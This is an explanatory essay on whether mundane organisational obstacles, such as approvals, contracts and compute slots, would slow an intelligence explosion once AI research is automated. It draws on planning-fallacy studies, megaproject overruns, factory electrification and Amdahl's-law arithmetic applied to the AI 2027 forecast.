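# The "dumb impediments" objection: would leftover obstacles slow the path from automated AI research to a singularity?

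## What does the objection say, and what does it assume?

The "dumb impediments" objection is that ordinary hold-ups, such as an unsigned contract or an approval nobody has got round to giving, would slow AI progress even after AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves, as they slow most other projects. It is a response to the many people who expect AI to improve very fast from that point.

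Automated AI research means AI systems doing all the research and engineering that human staff now do to improve AI. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. He puts the chance of such a system by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, a view he calls reluctant. Today's systems fall short of his description. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes AI as increasingly integral to research at the leading AI companies, but Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that human programmers were still directing the work as of July 2026.

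### The feedback loop

The expectation of very fast improvement goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Marcus quotes the passage in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*.

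Current versions of the argument start with less capable AI. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put one to the podcaster Dwarkesh in an August 2026 debate, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. His version needs only AI systems that roughly match the top human experts at AI research. Those systems produce smarter systems, which do the next round of research. Greenblatt's median expectation is four or five years of AI progress in one year.

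An intelligence explosion, in this modern sense, is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating pace. A "software" intelligence explosion happens without additional computing hardware. One example from the debate compares OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, with Anthropic's 2026 model Mythos, which Greenblatt estimates took a little over a thousand times as much computation to train. To get from GPT-3 to Mythos in a year on the older hardware, researchers, whether human or AI, would have to make up that whole difference with better methods.

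The word "singularity" is used more loosely. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* traces it from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, about technology carrying human affairs to a point beyond which they could not continue as before, to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In 1993, Vinge predicted self-improving superhuman machines within thirty years. Marcus lists several rival meanings, including people merging with AI through brain interfaces. The objection relies only on the sense of a singularity as the point at which the acceleration makes technological change too fast for people to foresee or steer.

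That definition doesn't require infinite growth. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) treats the singularity thesis as a claim about the growth rate of machine intelligence, and points out that a savings account at 1% interest also grows exponentially, but nobody calls that a wealth explosion. Because the rate matters, even an objection about slowness alone deserves attention. If growth stayed slow enough for long enough, people might be able to follow and steer what happens.

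### The argument in premises

The objection starts from the fact that design is the only activity in Good's loop, while a company that improves its AI also has to book computers, sign contracts, get approvals and fit new code into systems that other teams run.

The phrase "dumb impediments" has no known author, though "impediment" is a standard word in project management. *Getting to Done* (2017), a post on the software-teamwork site Scrum.org, defines an impediment as "anything that is slowing down or blocking a team" from delivering work of value, whether the trouble lies in technology, process or people. The objection concerns a narrower class, mundane obstacles. A mundane obstacle holds up a project although removing it takes no new insight, only attention, labour, authority or money. The argument then runs:

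1. Projects often stall on mundane obstacles after people have finished the central task.
2. Automating machine-learning research completes a central task in this sense.
3. Nobody will clear the leftover obstacles at the speed of the automated research.

Therefore the path to a singularity is slower than the automation alone suggests.

Premise 1 is a claim about past human projects. The pattern it describes only has to hold often, and the premise supports only a presumption about the next project.

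Premise 2 is hard to pin down because it doesn't specify whether automating research includes clearing the obstacles that already take up much of a researcher's day, such as fixing bugs, restarting failed jobs and finding the right dataset. One answer comes from an online discussion of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. A participant in *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* reads each of the scenario's milestones as a statement about the weakest capability involved. On this reading, a superhuman AI researcher, meaning a system better than the best humans at AI research, must beat them at whatever task would otherwise hold up the work.

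That reading narrows the objection considerably. Bugs and failed jobs are part of research and engineering, so if AI systems do all of that work, they deal with these too. The leftover obstacles must come from people outside the research staff, such as lawyers, security reviewers, purchasing departments, executives and suppliers. If AI systems still need a human researcher to chase failed jobs, the research isn't fully automated.

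Some people who expect enormous effects from AI accept that leftover obstacles would matter. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century full automation* says that automating "almost everything" could differ greatly from automating everything, and that any tasks still needing humans would have to be "quite a small and limited set" to avoid slowing things a lot. People disagree about how many obstacles would remain and how long they would take to clear.

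Premise 3 is therefore the one people usually reject. They reply that superhuman systems would clear such obstacles quickly, just as they would do the research quickly. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander applies this argument to businesses adopting AI. He argues that adopting computers was hard because a company needed an IT department, security experts and specialist software, whereas a sufficiently general AI could do that work itself, starting the day after the customer signed. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues similarly by comparing imaginary companies. On its argument, anyone who thinks a laboratory with fewer researchers and less time would achieve much less with the same total computing power should also expect a laboratory with a vast, fast automated staff to achieve much more.

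Greenblatt's account of the recent past gives the reply some support. Dwarkesh asked him why the many researchers trying to make language models reason in 2022 hadn't succeeded sooner. Part of his answer was that they would have gone faster if they could have run each experiment as soon as they thought of it, without bugs. So mundane obstacles did slow AI research, and quick, careful labour removes obstacles of that kind. The dispute over premise 3 is mainly about whether the same holds for obstacles that need someone else's approval.

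The conclusion also depends on the baseline. "Slower than the automation alone suggests" means slower than a forecast that counts only the speed of the research, and some forecasts already include other delays. In *AI 2027*, research accelerates from twice to a hundred times its ordinary speed. Nathan Lambert, who thinks this very unlikely, notes in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that the figure includes the time to train models as well as the time to write code. A critic who wants to adjust a forecast for waiting should first check which delays it already includes.

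### A test for "mundane"

Almost any delay can look silly from outside, so the objection needs a way to tell which ones are dumb impediments. A workable test is whether a competent person with authority and enough working hours could remove the obstacle without a new idea. An obstacle doesn't pass if removing it also requires waiting months for something to finish.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system finds a better training method, and small experiments confirm it the same day. The full training run then has to wait for a slot on the computing cluster, a licence for some data and a security review. It starts seventeen days after the discovery.

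The wait for a cluster slot is a dumb impediment if another team reserved the machines, no longer needs them and forgot to release them. A manager with authority over both teams could fix that with one message. If every chip is busy with work of equal value, the manager can only shift the shortage from one team to another. The shortage is then a hard limit, meaning a scarcity or waiting time that attention and authority alone do not remove.

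The data licence is mundane if the owner has named an acceptable price and the contract is waiting for a lawyer to read it. It isn't if the owner refuses to sell at any price, since nobody in the company has authority over the owner. The security review is mundane if a reviewer could finish it in an afternoon but hasn't had time. If it requires watching the new model in use for a fixed week, it is another hard limit. If nobody yet knows how to tell whether the new method makes a model less safe, the company has an unsolved research problem, which the test rules out because it calls for a new idea.

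So the same item on a project plan can be mundane or not, depending on why it is taking so long. We can't conclude much from a list of typical delays in AI companies until we know the cause of each one. The bottleneck is the item that currently sets the pace, whether or not it is mundane.

Needham (2010), in *Agile*, reports a similar distinction from project management. Steve Garnett calls an obstacle an impediment if the people facing it believe they can remove it, and a constraint if they don't believe so or don't wish to try. The test for "mundane" doesn't depend on belief, but belief helps explain how an obstacle that one phone call would clear can last for months, because everyone involved has come to treat it as fixed. A lack of authority can also make an obstacle last. An AI system that isn't allowed to sign contracts has to wait for someone who is, however good it is at research.

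The test also separates the objection from similar ones that could be right even in a company with no mundane obstacles. The closest is *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*. Amdahl's law is a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only as far as the remaining parts allow, whether those parts are mundane or not. Lambert's own case against *AI 2027* rests largely on the messiness of AI research, which he thinks depends more on good data, and on the intuitions researchers build by exploring it, than on quick trial and error against a narrow score. He adds that computing power is scarce at all the top laboratories, which is also a different objection, because making an office more efficient doesn't produce more chips. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that two research teams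 need not make twice the progress of one, since they may repeat each other's work. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

### A delay, a cap on speed, or a full stop

"Slower" can mean quite different things, and people on both sides slide between them.

If the licence in the invented case covers all the company's future models, the company loses seventeen days once and then works at full speed. This one-off delay pushes every later date back by seventeen days but doesn't change the growth rate.

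Now suppose the security review recurs in every research generation, meaning every full cycle in which AI systems design, train, test and deploy their successor. If the review takes a month and the next cycle can't begin until it ends, the company completes at most twelve generations a year, however fast the research gets. A recurring delay like this limits the number of generations, but not how much each one improves on the last. Twelve very large improvements in a year might still amount to an intelligence explosion.

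The three premises support a delay but not a permanent stop, which would require an obstacle that nobody ever clears. By definition, a competent person with authority and time could remove a mundane obstacle. A government ban on further training, or a company's decision against it, could stop the loop for good, but then the reasons for that choice are what matter. The premises support a cap only if the obstacles return with each generation and take longer to clear than the research itself.

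### Which stretch of the path

Three gaps separate today's AI from a transformed economy, and people often use evidence about one to argue about another.

AI systems must first become able to do all of the research. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues that people underestimate how far off this is, because some of the skills a project needs never appear as items on a to-do list. If so, full automation will arrive later than people expect. Greenblatt expects it around 2030 or 2031, somewhat after the date by which Clark thinks it more likely than not.

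The objection concerns the next gap, from fully automated research to superhuman systems, meaning systems better than the best humans across most kinds of work. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers to suppose that full automation had already happened and to say what would follow. Greenblatt told Dwarkesh that if he saw AI systems fully automating AI research, he would expect systems that beat all humans on the job probably within a year. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a wider spread of odds and starts from a different point, AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that getting from there to AI plainly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields takes less than one year, 50% that it takes less than four and 75% that it takes less than ten.

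The objection is strongest against people who expect the shortest path from automated AI research to a singularity. Three months of waiting for signatures would make a one-year path 25% longer, but on a ten-year path the same delay would fall within the forecast's uncertainty.

The last gap is between superhuman systems and their effects in the wider economy. Alexander gives even odds that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will be doing half of them in less than ten years, and he attributes most of the longer possibilities to regulation. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) makes a related argument, that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Much of the familiar evidence that technology spreads slowly concerns this gap, including Alexander's estimate that personal computers took roughly twenty years to go from being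 invaluable in most jobs to being used in most. It is weak evidence about the middle gap, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals, banks or law firms to adopt it. Alexander expects that in most futures superhuman AI will exist before human-level AI has finished spreading.

The last two gaps are less distinct than this suggests. A singularity is a change in technology as a whole, and new technology needs factories and laboratories as well as software. Alexander concedes that slow adoption could limit how fast even a superintelligent AI advances technology. An AI company might therefore overcome every mundane obstacle within the company and build superhuman systems on schedule, then face new obstacles outside it.

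## How often do ordinary projects stall after the hard part is done?

Most people can name a project that stalled on something mundane after the central task was done, as premise 1 describes, but we can't judge from examples how common such projects are. Researchers have studied lateness in students' everyday tasks and in big investments such as bridges and power stations. They found that projects usually finish later than planned, but they didn't record at what stage the delays occurred.

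### How late projects run

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to expect their own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. In the first study of *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), an interviewer asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo, whose honours theses were nearly complete, when they would hand them in. The 33 who finished while researchers were keeping records had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The other four still hadn't finished two semesters later. The students had also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half met that date.

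This study is the closest match to the objection, because the students were near the end when they made their forecasts. But the only outcome it recorded was the date each thesis was submitted, so the students could have spent the extra three weeks getting a missing signature or fixing a chapter that didn't work.

Smaller tasks ran late too. Students who meant to finish a piece of coursework within the week expected it to take 5.8 days, and it took 10.7. For jobs outside their studies, such as fixing a bicycle, they expected 5.0 days and needed 9.2. *Backward planning*, a later paper on this bias, lists studies that found the bias in personal, academic and work-related tasks.

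Finishing later than predicted often does no harm. Sixty-two of the students had a deadline for their coursework, on average 12.9 days away. They predicted on average that they would finish in 5.9 days, but they took 11.0. Most missed their own forecast, but four in five met the deadline.

In another study, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while making their forecasts. About 71% of the thoughts were about plans for the work and its likely progress, and 3% were about things that might go wrong. When the students explained why an earlier project had run late, they tended to blame outside circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. An engineer who blames last month's delay on one freak cluster failure is reasoning the same way.

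Two further experiments complicate this research's support for the objection. Students' optimism disappeared when the researchers told them to connect their forecasts with their own past experience. Observers overestimated how long other people would take to finish. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a forecast about its own project, so if AI companies behave like students, we should expect it to be optimistic. By the same reasoning, an outside critic who has seen many projects stall may overestimate the delay.

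Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor at the IT University of Copenhagen, has collected data on much larger projects. His database holds more than 16,000 of them, from over 20 fields and 136 countries, going back to 1910, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*. In a summary of their book *How Big Things Get Done*, Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner report that nearly 48% of big projects finish on budget. Only 8.5% finish both on budget and on time, and 0.5% also deliver the expected benefits. By subtraction, about 39% finish on budget but late. The total share of late projects is probably higher, since many of those that went over budget were likely late too.

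In one extreme case, Scotland's parliament building went 978% over budget. Flyvbjerg and Gardner report that most kinds of project have "fat tails", meaning that disasters are far more likely than people suppose. Typical delays are therefore a poor guide to the longest ones.

They blame much of the trouble on rushed starts. People who hurry into construction plan superficially and meet problems later, when fixing them costs more. Projects also grow. In one of their examples, a couple who set out to renovate a kitchen kept adding to the job until the entire apartment was torn up. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) summarises another cause from Flyvbjerg's academic work: forecasters deliberately understate costs so that their project wins approval over its competitors. Where that happens, the overrun is evidence of a dishonest forecast,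 and the project may have met no unusual obstacle.

Results from other research on transport projects are more mixed. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reviews a study of Zambian roads in which the main causes of rising costs included floods, changes of scope, strikes, technical challenges, inflation and pressure from local government. Some of these are mundane. A minister with enough authority could settle a dispute with a local council, for example, but could not prevent a flood. In the Netherlands, 55% of the projects in *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) cost more than the estimate and 44% cost less. The Dutch figures concern money and not time, but they give reason not to assume that every set of projects resembles Flyvbjerg's.

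### What lateness leaves unproved

To count the stalls that premise 1 describes, a researcher would have to record each project's central task, when people finished it, when the whole project came into use, and what happened in between. It would be best to name the central task in advance, because in hindsight people are tempted to call whatever took longest the hard part, and by that definition no project stalls after the hard part is done.

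Figures for lateness don't show how often projects stall after the hard part is done. A project can be late with no leftover obstacle, because the central task itself overran or because the estimate was deliberately low. It can also finish on time after a long stall if the schedule allowed for one, as when a team plans six months of waiting for permits and gets them in six months. So overrun figures could overstate or understate how often premise 1 holds.

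### Three famous late projects

Buehler and colleagues open their paper with some well-known construction delays, but most of these don't show a project stalling after the hard part was done. The Sydney Opera House was due in 1963 and opened in 1973. According to Flyvbjerg and Gardner, the builders had to dynamite much of their work partway through and start again, so the delay came from the central task. Canada promised British Columbia a railway to the Pacific by 1881 and completed it in 1885, after an economic depression and political changes. The lack of money and authority looks like a mundane obstacle, but it delayed the building of the railway itself.

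Montreal's Olympic stadium is a better example. In 1969, the city's mayor promised that the 1976 Games would have the first stadium with a retractable roof. The Games took place on schedule without the roof, which came thirteen years late, in 1989. Buehler and colleagues attribute the delay to economic problems, strikes and other construction delays. Engineering problems may also have contributed, since no stadium had had such a roof before. The roof probably also became less urgent once the Games were over. It cost $120 million, as much as the mayor had promised the entire Olympics would cost.

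### Electric motors in factories

American factories took decades to adopt electric motors that already worked. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first reliable direct-current motors of more than one horsepower to 1885, when Frank Sprague introduced them. If we count that as the hard part, the rest was slow. Electric motors made up less than 5% of factories' capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. David (1990) places the 50% mark roughly two decades into the twentieth century, about 35 years after Sprague's motors.

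In the old factories, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Early adopters replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. That didn't save them much, because fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production. The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. They could then arrange the machines in the order the work was done. Devine quotes an engineer who wrote in 1901 that output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce.

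David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, argue that factories were slow to adopt electricity before the 1920s largely because replacing plants that still worked was unprofitable. Adoption sped up after power from regional utilities became much cheaper between 1914 and 1917. Political changes helped by largely freeing utilities from regulation by town governments, and investors then financed wider networks. In the 1920s, good conditions for investment led firms to build new factories around electricity. Manufacturing productivity, which had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year, though David and Wright think changes in the labour market were also responsible.

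Town regulation was a mundane obstacle, since removing it took authority but no new idea. The old factories are harder to classify. An owner with enough money could have replaced a working plant but would have lost money by doing so, so waiting was a sensible decision, not an oversight. The new layouts took some insight. In the 1890s, most engineers still advised against separate motors for all but the largest machines, partly because the motors needed far more total capacity. Manufacturers learned only from experience that energy savings were the smallest benefit. Mundane obstacles therefore account for only part of the 35 years, and nobody has measured how large a part.

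The wait also depended on the adopter. According to Devine, the first large-scale use of motors to drive separate groups of machines was probably at General Electric's own works in Schenectady, New York, where 43 motors were running by 1892. A shoe factory in Maine used a motor to turn its old shafts until 1962. An AI company that uses its own model for research is, like General Electric, adopting a technology it makes, so the 35-year figure is a better guide to the later spread of AI through the economy than to its use within AI companies.

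### Why leftover work is easy to miss

We might have reasons to expect stalls even without a count of them. Steve Newman, a co-creator of Google Docs, argues on Second Thoughts, for example, that people who divide a project into tasks lose sight of what connects the tasks. Someone who finishes a piece of a large program also understands the rest of it a little better. They may have found a useful way to test it, or a small reason for doubt that, together with twenty others, eventually changes the whole plan. If a separate AI agent does each piece and then forgets it, nobody accumulates that knowledge.

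Newman contrasts two projects of his own. He and two friends built the first version of Writely, which became Google Docs, in about four months. They could keep the whole system in mind and fixed problems as they arose. Scalyr, a company he founded in 2011, took about a hundred person-years. Its software ran across thousands of servers, so the engineers couldn't keep up by repairing faults one at a time. They had to notice patterns and find single changes that would eliminate whole categories of faults. When Scalyr's largest customer left, its leaders spent months working out a new direction and years following it.

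Very little of this is mundane, since seeing a pattern in a month of faults and choosing a new strategy both take insight. Newman's argument is therefore mainly evidence about when full automation will arrive. It gives less reason to expect stalls afterwards, because a system that can do all the work of the research staff must already have the skills he describes.

Readers of the essay disagree about how far it applies to AI companies. One commenter with experience of language-model research writes that the average project lasts three or four months, that even major projects rarely take more than nine, and that most of those that do can easily be split into parts. Another writes that AI produces more than 90% of their code but hasn't sped up their work at all, because writing code was only a small part of it. This fits the objection, but it is only one programmer's experience.

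John Salvatier, who helped his father with building work as a teenager, gives a more general explanation in *Reality has a surprising amount of detail*. He argues that the details that cause problems are almost invisible until someone notices them and seem obvious afterwards. His main example is a set of basement stairs. The boards turn out to have warped as they dried, screws pull the brackets out of line unless the builder drills guide holes first, and screws that are too long stick out of the steps. None of these problems needs a new idea once someone has noticed it, but noticing can be difficult. People widely used alcohol thermometers before the physicist Jean-André De Luc found, through careful work in the eighteenth century, that their readings didn't rise evenly with temperature.

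If Salvatier is right, automated AI research will meet hold-ups that nobody lists today. His examples are weaker evidence of how long each would last, since a warped board means only one trip back to the lumber yard. He also observes that people who have practised a task wonder why it ever gave them trouble, and AI companies get a lot of practice at training models. Rao, in *Does Reality Have a Surprising Lack of Detail?*, raises the opposite possibility, that a lot of detail can follow from a few rules. The example is an intricate animation whose code fits in a single tweet, though it also draws on a library of other code. When many snags follow from a few rules, someone who learns the rules can clear many snags at once, as Scalyr's engineers did with their faults.

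### Which projects does an AI company's work resemble?

The delay we should expect at an AI company depends on which past projects we compare it with. Stalls seem more common than they are because they are easier to remember than smooth finishes. An unfinished stadium roof stays in the news for thirteen years, while few people talk about an office that opened on time. Many stalled projects also mattered little to the people who could have finished them. A student can leave a bicycle unrepaired for another week with little consequence. An AI company has more reason to finish its next model, because the model is its main investment and its rivals are close behind.

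Urgent, well-funded programmes can remove a lot of routine waiting. Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, paid manufacturers to produce doses while the trials were still running, so that a vaccine that passed wouldn't have to wait for production to start. The government accepted that it might have to throw some doses away. The trials still took months, because researchers had to wait for enough participants to fall ill.

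Money and importance don't guarantee a quick finish, though. The big projects in Flyvbjerg's database mattered to their backers, yet NASA's James Webb Space Telescope still went 450% over budget. Private ownership doesn't seem to help either. The Wall Street Journal's *'How Big Things Get Done' Review* (2023) notes that the businesses in the database misjudged costs and risks as readily as the governments did.

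Good management may help more. Heathrow's Terminal 5 finished on budget and on time, although airport terminals are among the hardest projects to deliver. Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute this to contracts that gave the firms no incentive to blame each other, and to a workforce that felt free to report problems. The managers found and cleared mundane obstacles early, and needed no new technology. The two successes show that long stalls are avoidable, though not that any determined organisation can avoid them.

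An AI company's projects belong in different comparison groups. Building a data centre resembles the projects in Flyvbjerg's database, with a large site and many contractors. If the commenter on Newman's essay is right, research and training are different because they consist of shorter projects that much the same staff repeat. Newman quotes Nathan Lambert, who describes his job in model training as a constant effort to predict blockers and get the resources to fix them. A company that gives experienced researchers that job is unlikely to leave a mundane obstacle in place for years.

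Premise 1 is therefore only a weak reason to expect long stalls in the research itself. Delays of days or weeks are still plausible, and they could matter if they recur in every research generation. Longer stalls are most likely when progress depends on someone at another organization, such as a power company or a regulator, who has other priorities.

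## How can a small leftover set the pace of the whole?

Five days of waiting for approvals hardly matter in a project that takes a hundred days. If AI systems cut the other ninety-five days to one, the wait takes up five of the remaining six days. Amdahl's law gives the size of this effect. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967 about programs running on several processors at once, but the arithmetic applies to any fixed list of steps done one after another.

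### Amdahl's law

Let p be the share of the original time that someone manages to accelerate, and let s be the number of times faster that share now goes. Take the original time as 1. The part that nobody accelerated still takes 1 − p, and the accelerated part takes p/s. The speed-up of the whole job is the old time divided by the new time:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the hundred-day project, p is 0.95. If the research goes 10 times faster, it takes 9.5 days instead of 95. With the five days of approvals, the project takes 14.5 days, which is 6.9 times faster overall. If the research goes 100 times faster, the project takes 5.95 days, a speed-up of 16.8. The speed-up can never exceed 20, however fast the research gets, because the approvals still take five days.

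At s = 100, the approvals take up 84% of the schedule, though they are no slower than before. Halving the approval time would shorten the project from 5.95 days to 3.45, while making the research another ten times faster would shorten it only to about 5.1.

The formula assumes that the work to be done stays the same. If AI systems choose experiments well enough to need only half as many, they also avoid any approvals the other half would have needed, and the project can exceed the limit of 20. The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another, which is rarely true of a whole project.

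### The critical path

When some steps overlap, the length of a project depends on its critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. The invented training run needed a cluster slot, a data licence and a security review. If the company seeks all three on the same day, and the slot takes six days, the review nine and the licence seventeen, the run starts after seventeen days. Getting the slot immediately would save nothing. Getting the licence immediately would save only eight days, because the company would still have to wait nine days for the review.

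An obstacle that would slow future projects may therefore have caused no delays so far. Suppose the research for a new model takes sixty days, and a supplier contract, started on the same day, takes ten. Nobody waits for the contract, so it wouldn't appear in a record of past delays. If AI systems then do the research twenty times faster, in three days, the project still takes ten days because of the contract. The overall speed-up is 6 instead of 20. A critic who lists only the obstacles that delay AI companies today will miss some obstacles of this kind.

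The same reasoning can favour a large speed-up. A commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* imagines 200 activities, of which 199 would take people one year each and the last would take them a hundred. Suppose an AI system is half as fast as people at the short activities but a hundred times as fast at the long one. If all the activities can run at once, it finishes in two years. Steve Newman, who wrote the post, replied that no single activity slows human AI research nearly that much.

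Waiting for several things at once is quicker than waiting for them in turn, but it usually takes longer than the average wait. Suppose a training run needs sign-offs from ten people, and each takes a week on average. Assume the waits are independent and exponentially distributed, which means that an outstanding sign-off is as likely to arrive tomorrow after a month as after a day. With ten people still to answer, the first answer comes after a tenth of a week on average. The next takes another ninth of a week, and so on until only one person is left, who takes a further week on average. The expected total is:

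1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 2.9 weeks

So the run is delayed almost three weeks by sign-offs that each take one week on average, and about a third of that time is spent waiting for the last person. The total grows slowly with the number of sign-offs. A hundred would take about 5.2 weeks.

If all ten sign-offs instead had to go through one lawyer who spent a week on each, they would take ten weeks. If the waits had fat tails, as delays did in many of the big projects Flyvbjerg studied, the slowest of the ten could take far longer than three weeks.

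### One-off and recurring delays

The examples so far cover a single project. Over many research generations, a recurring delay adds up to much more than a one-off delay.

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. The first research generation takes 12 months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten generations then take about 24 months (12 + 6 + 3 + …), and the tenth takes about seventeen hours. The table gives the total time in months with different delays added.

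| Delay | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 6 months, once, at the start | 29.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 month in every generation | 28.3 | 34.0 | 44.0 |
| 1 month in the first generation, then halving each time | 25.2 | 26.0 | 26.0 |

After five generations, the one-off delay is still longer than the total from the recurring one-month delay. After ten, the recurring delay totals ten months, and each further generation adds another month. It also caps the pace at one generation a month.

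The recurring delay is hard to recognise as a problem early on, because it takes up only one of the first generation's thirteen months. From the fifth generation onwards, it takes longer than the research. It lengthens the last five of the ten generations from about three weeks in total to more than five and a half months.

Overlap helps here too. If the recurring month is paperwork that can start on the same day as the research, each generation takes as long as the slower of the two instead of their sum. Ten generations then take 28.5 months instead of 34, but the pace still can't exceed one generation a month.

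When the delay halves along with the research time, it adds only two months in total, even over an unlimited number of generations. A slower decline would also make the delay much less important. If it shrank by just 10% each generation, ten generations would take about 30.5 months, and the delays could never add up to more than ten months. The arithmetic doesn't show whether delays would shrink as the AI systems improve, which is disputed.

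### Fast growth without infinite growth

In the example with no delay, the total time never passes 24 months, however many generations the company completes. If each generation doubles some measure of the systems' ability, that measure approaches infinity as month 24 nears. Mathematicians call this a finite-time blow-up. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defines a "strong" singularity as a finite-time blow-up in machine intelligence.

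Some well-known models of an intelligence explosion have this shape. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad describes one that Nick Bostrom published in 2014, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Critics see such results as a sign that a model is flawed. In a 2021 report on explosive economic growth for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson lists the prediction of infinite output among the objections to such models, but still concludes that explosive growth driven by advanced AI is plausible.

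A fixed recurring delay prevents the measure of ability from becoming infinite by any given date. If the delay limits progress to one generation a month, the measure can at most double each month.

Growth at that rate would still be extremely fast, since twelve doublings a year is a 4,096-fold increase. Thorstad notes that a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. One that doubles every month takes ten months, which could well be too fast for people to steer.

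So the length of the recurring delay matters more than its existence. If the delay were six months per generation, the measure could at most quadruple in a year, and a thousandfold increase would take about five years. That would leave much more time to respond. A critic who shows only that some delay would recur has ruled out infinite growth, but growth could still be very fast if the delay were short.

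### Applying the arithmetic to AI 2027

The *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to the AI 2027 scenario, is a good test because it gives numbers. It first estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or additional computing power. It then estimates how many times faster AI systems would make the work.

The first of the four main milestones is a superhuman coder, which can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than the best human at AI research. The last is artificial superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

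The last column below comes from Amdahl's law. It gives the most time, out of each year of the original work, that could stay at the old pace if the rest took no time.

| Milestone | Speed-up of AI research | Human-only time to the next milestone | Most that could stay at the old pace, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 3.4 years | 73 days |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 15 days |
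| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 35 hours |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | 4.4 hours |

At a constant 25 times the human pace, nineteen years of work would take about nine months. If the speed-up instead rises from 25 to 250, growing by the same percentage with each year's worth of work completed, the work takes about three and a half months. That is close to the four months between the forecast's central dates for the two milestones, July and November 2027.

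Suppose that 1% of the human-only time is waiting that AI systems can't shorten. For the nineteen-year stretch, 1% is about ten weeks, which would lengthen the three and a half months to almost six. For the ninety-five-year stretch, 1% is more than eleven months, but the central dates for that stretch, November 2027 and April 2028, are only five months apart.

This probably overstates the delay. Some of the waiting in ninety-five years of human work comes from yearly events such as budget rounds, and a company that finished the same work within months wouldn't go through ninety-five of those. It would still face any wait that comes with each experiment or each new model.

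The forecast is also so uncertain that mundane obstacles could delay its central dates by some months without making it wrong. Its 80% range for the nineteen years runs from 2.3 years to 380. For artificial superintelligence, its range of dates runs from June 2027 to later than 2100.

In an April 2025 post, Newman objected that the forecast depends on nearly every activity speeding up. Besides running experiments, AI companies collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test models for safety. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. Newman wrote that Amdahl's law often starts to limit progress at speed-ups as small as twofold, and called a forecast of a 2,000-fold speed-up "pricing to perfection".

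The forecast had already addressed this objection. It describes a hypothetical AI system that chooses experiments brilliantly but carries them out no faster than people do, when carrying them out takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 2 if the company still had to do the same work. But if each experiment teaches the company three times as much, it needs only a third as many, and progress can more than double. Newman accepted that better choices can compensate for slow work in some places, but not in all. For instance, if a company can't tell whether a model's answers to subjective questions are good, progress elsewhere won't quickly improve those answers.

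In the discussion below the post, Newman gave a numerical example. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. AI systems are far better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but they are no real help with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster.

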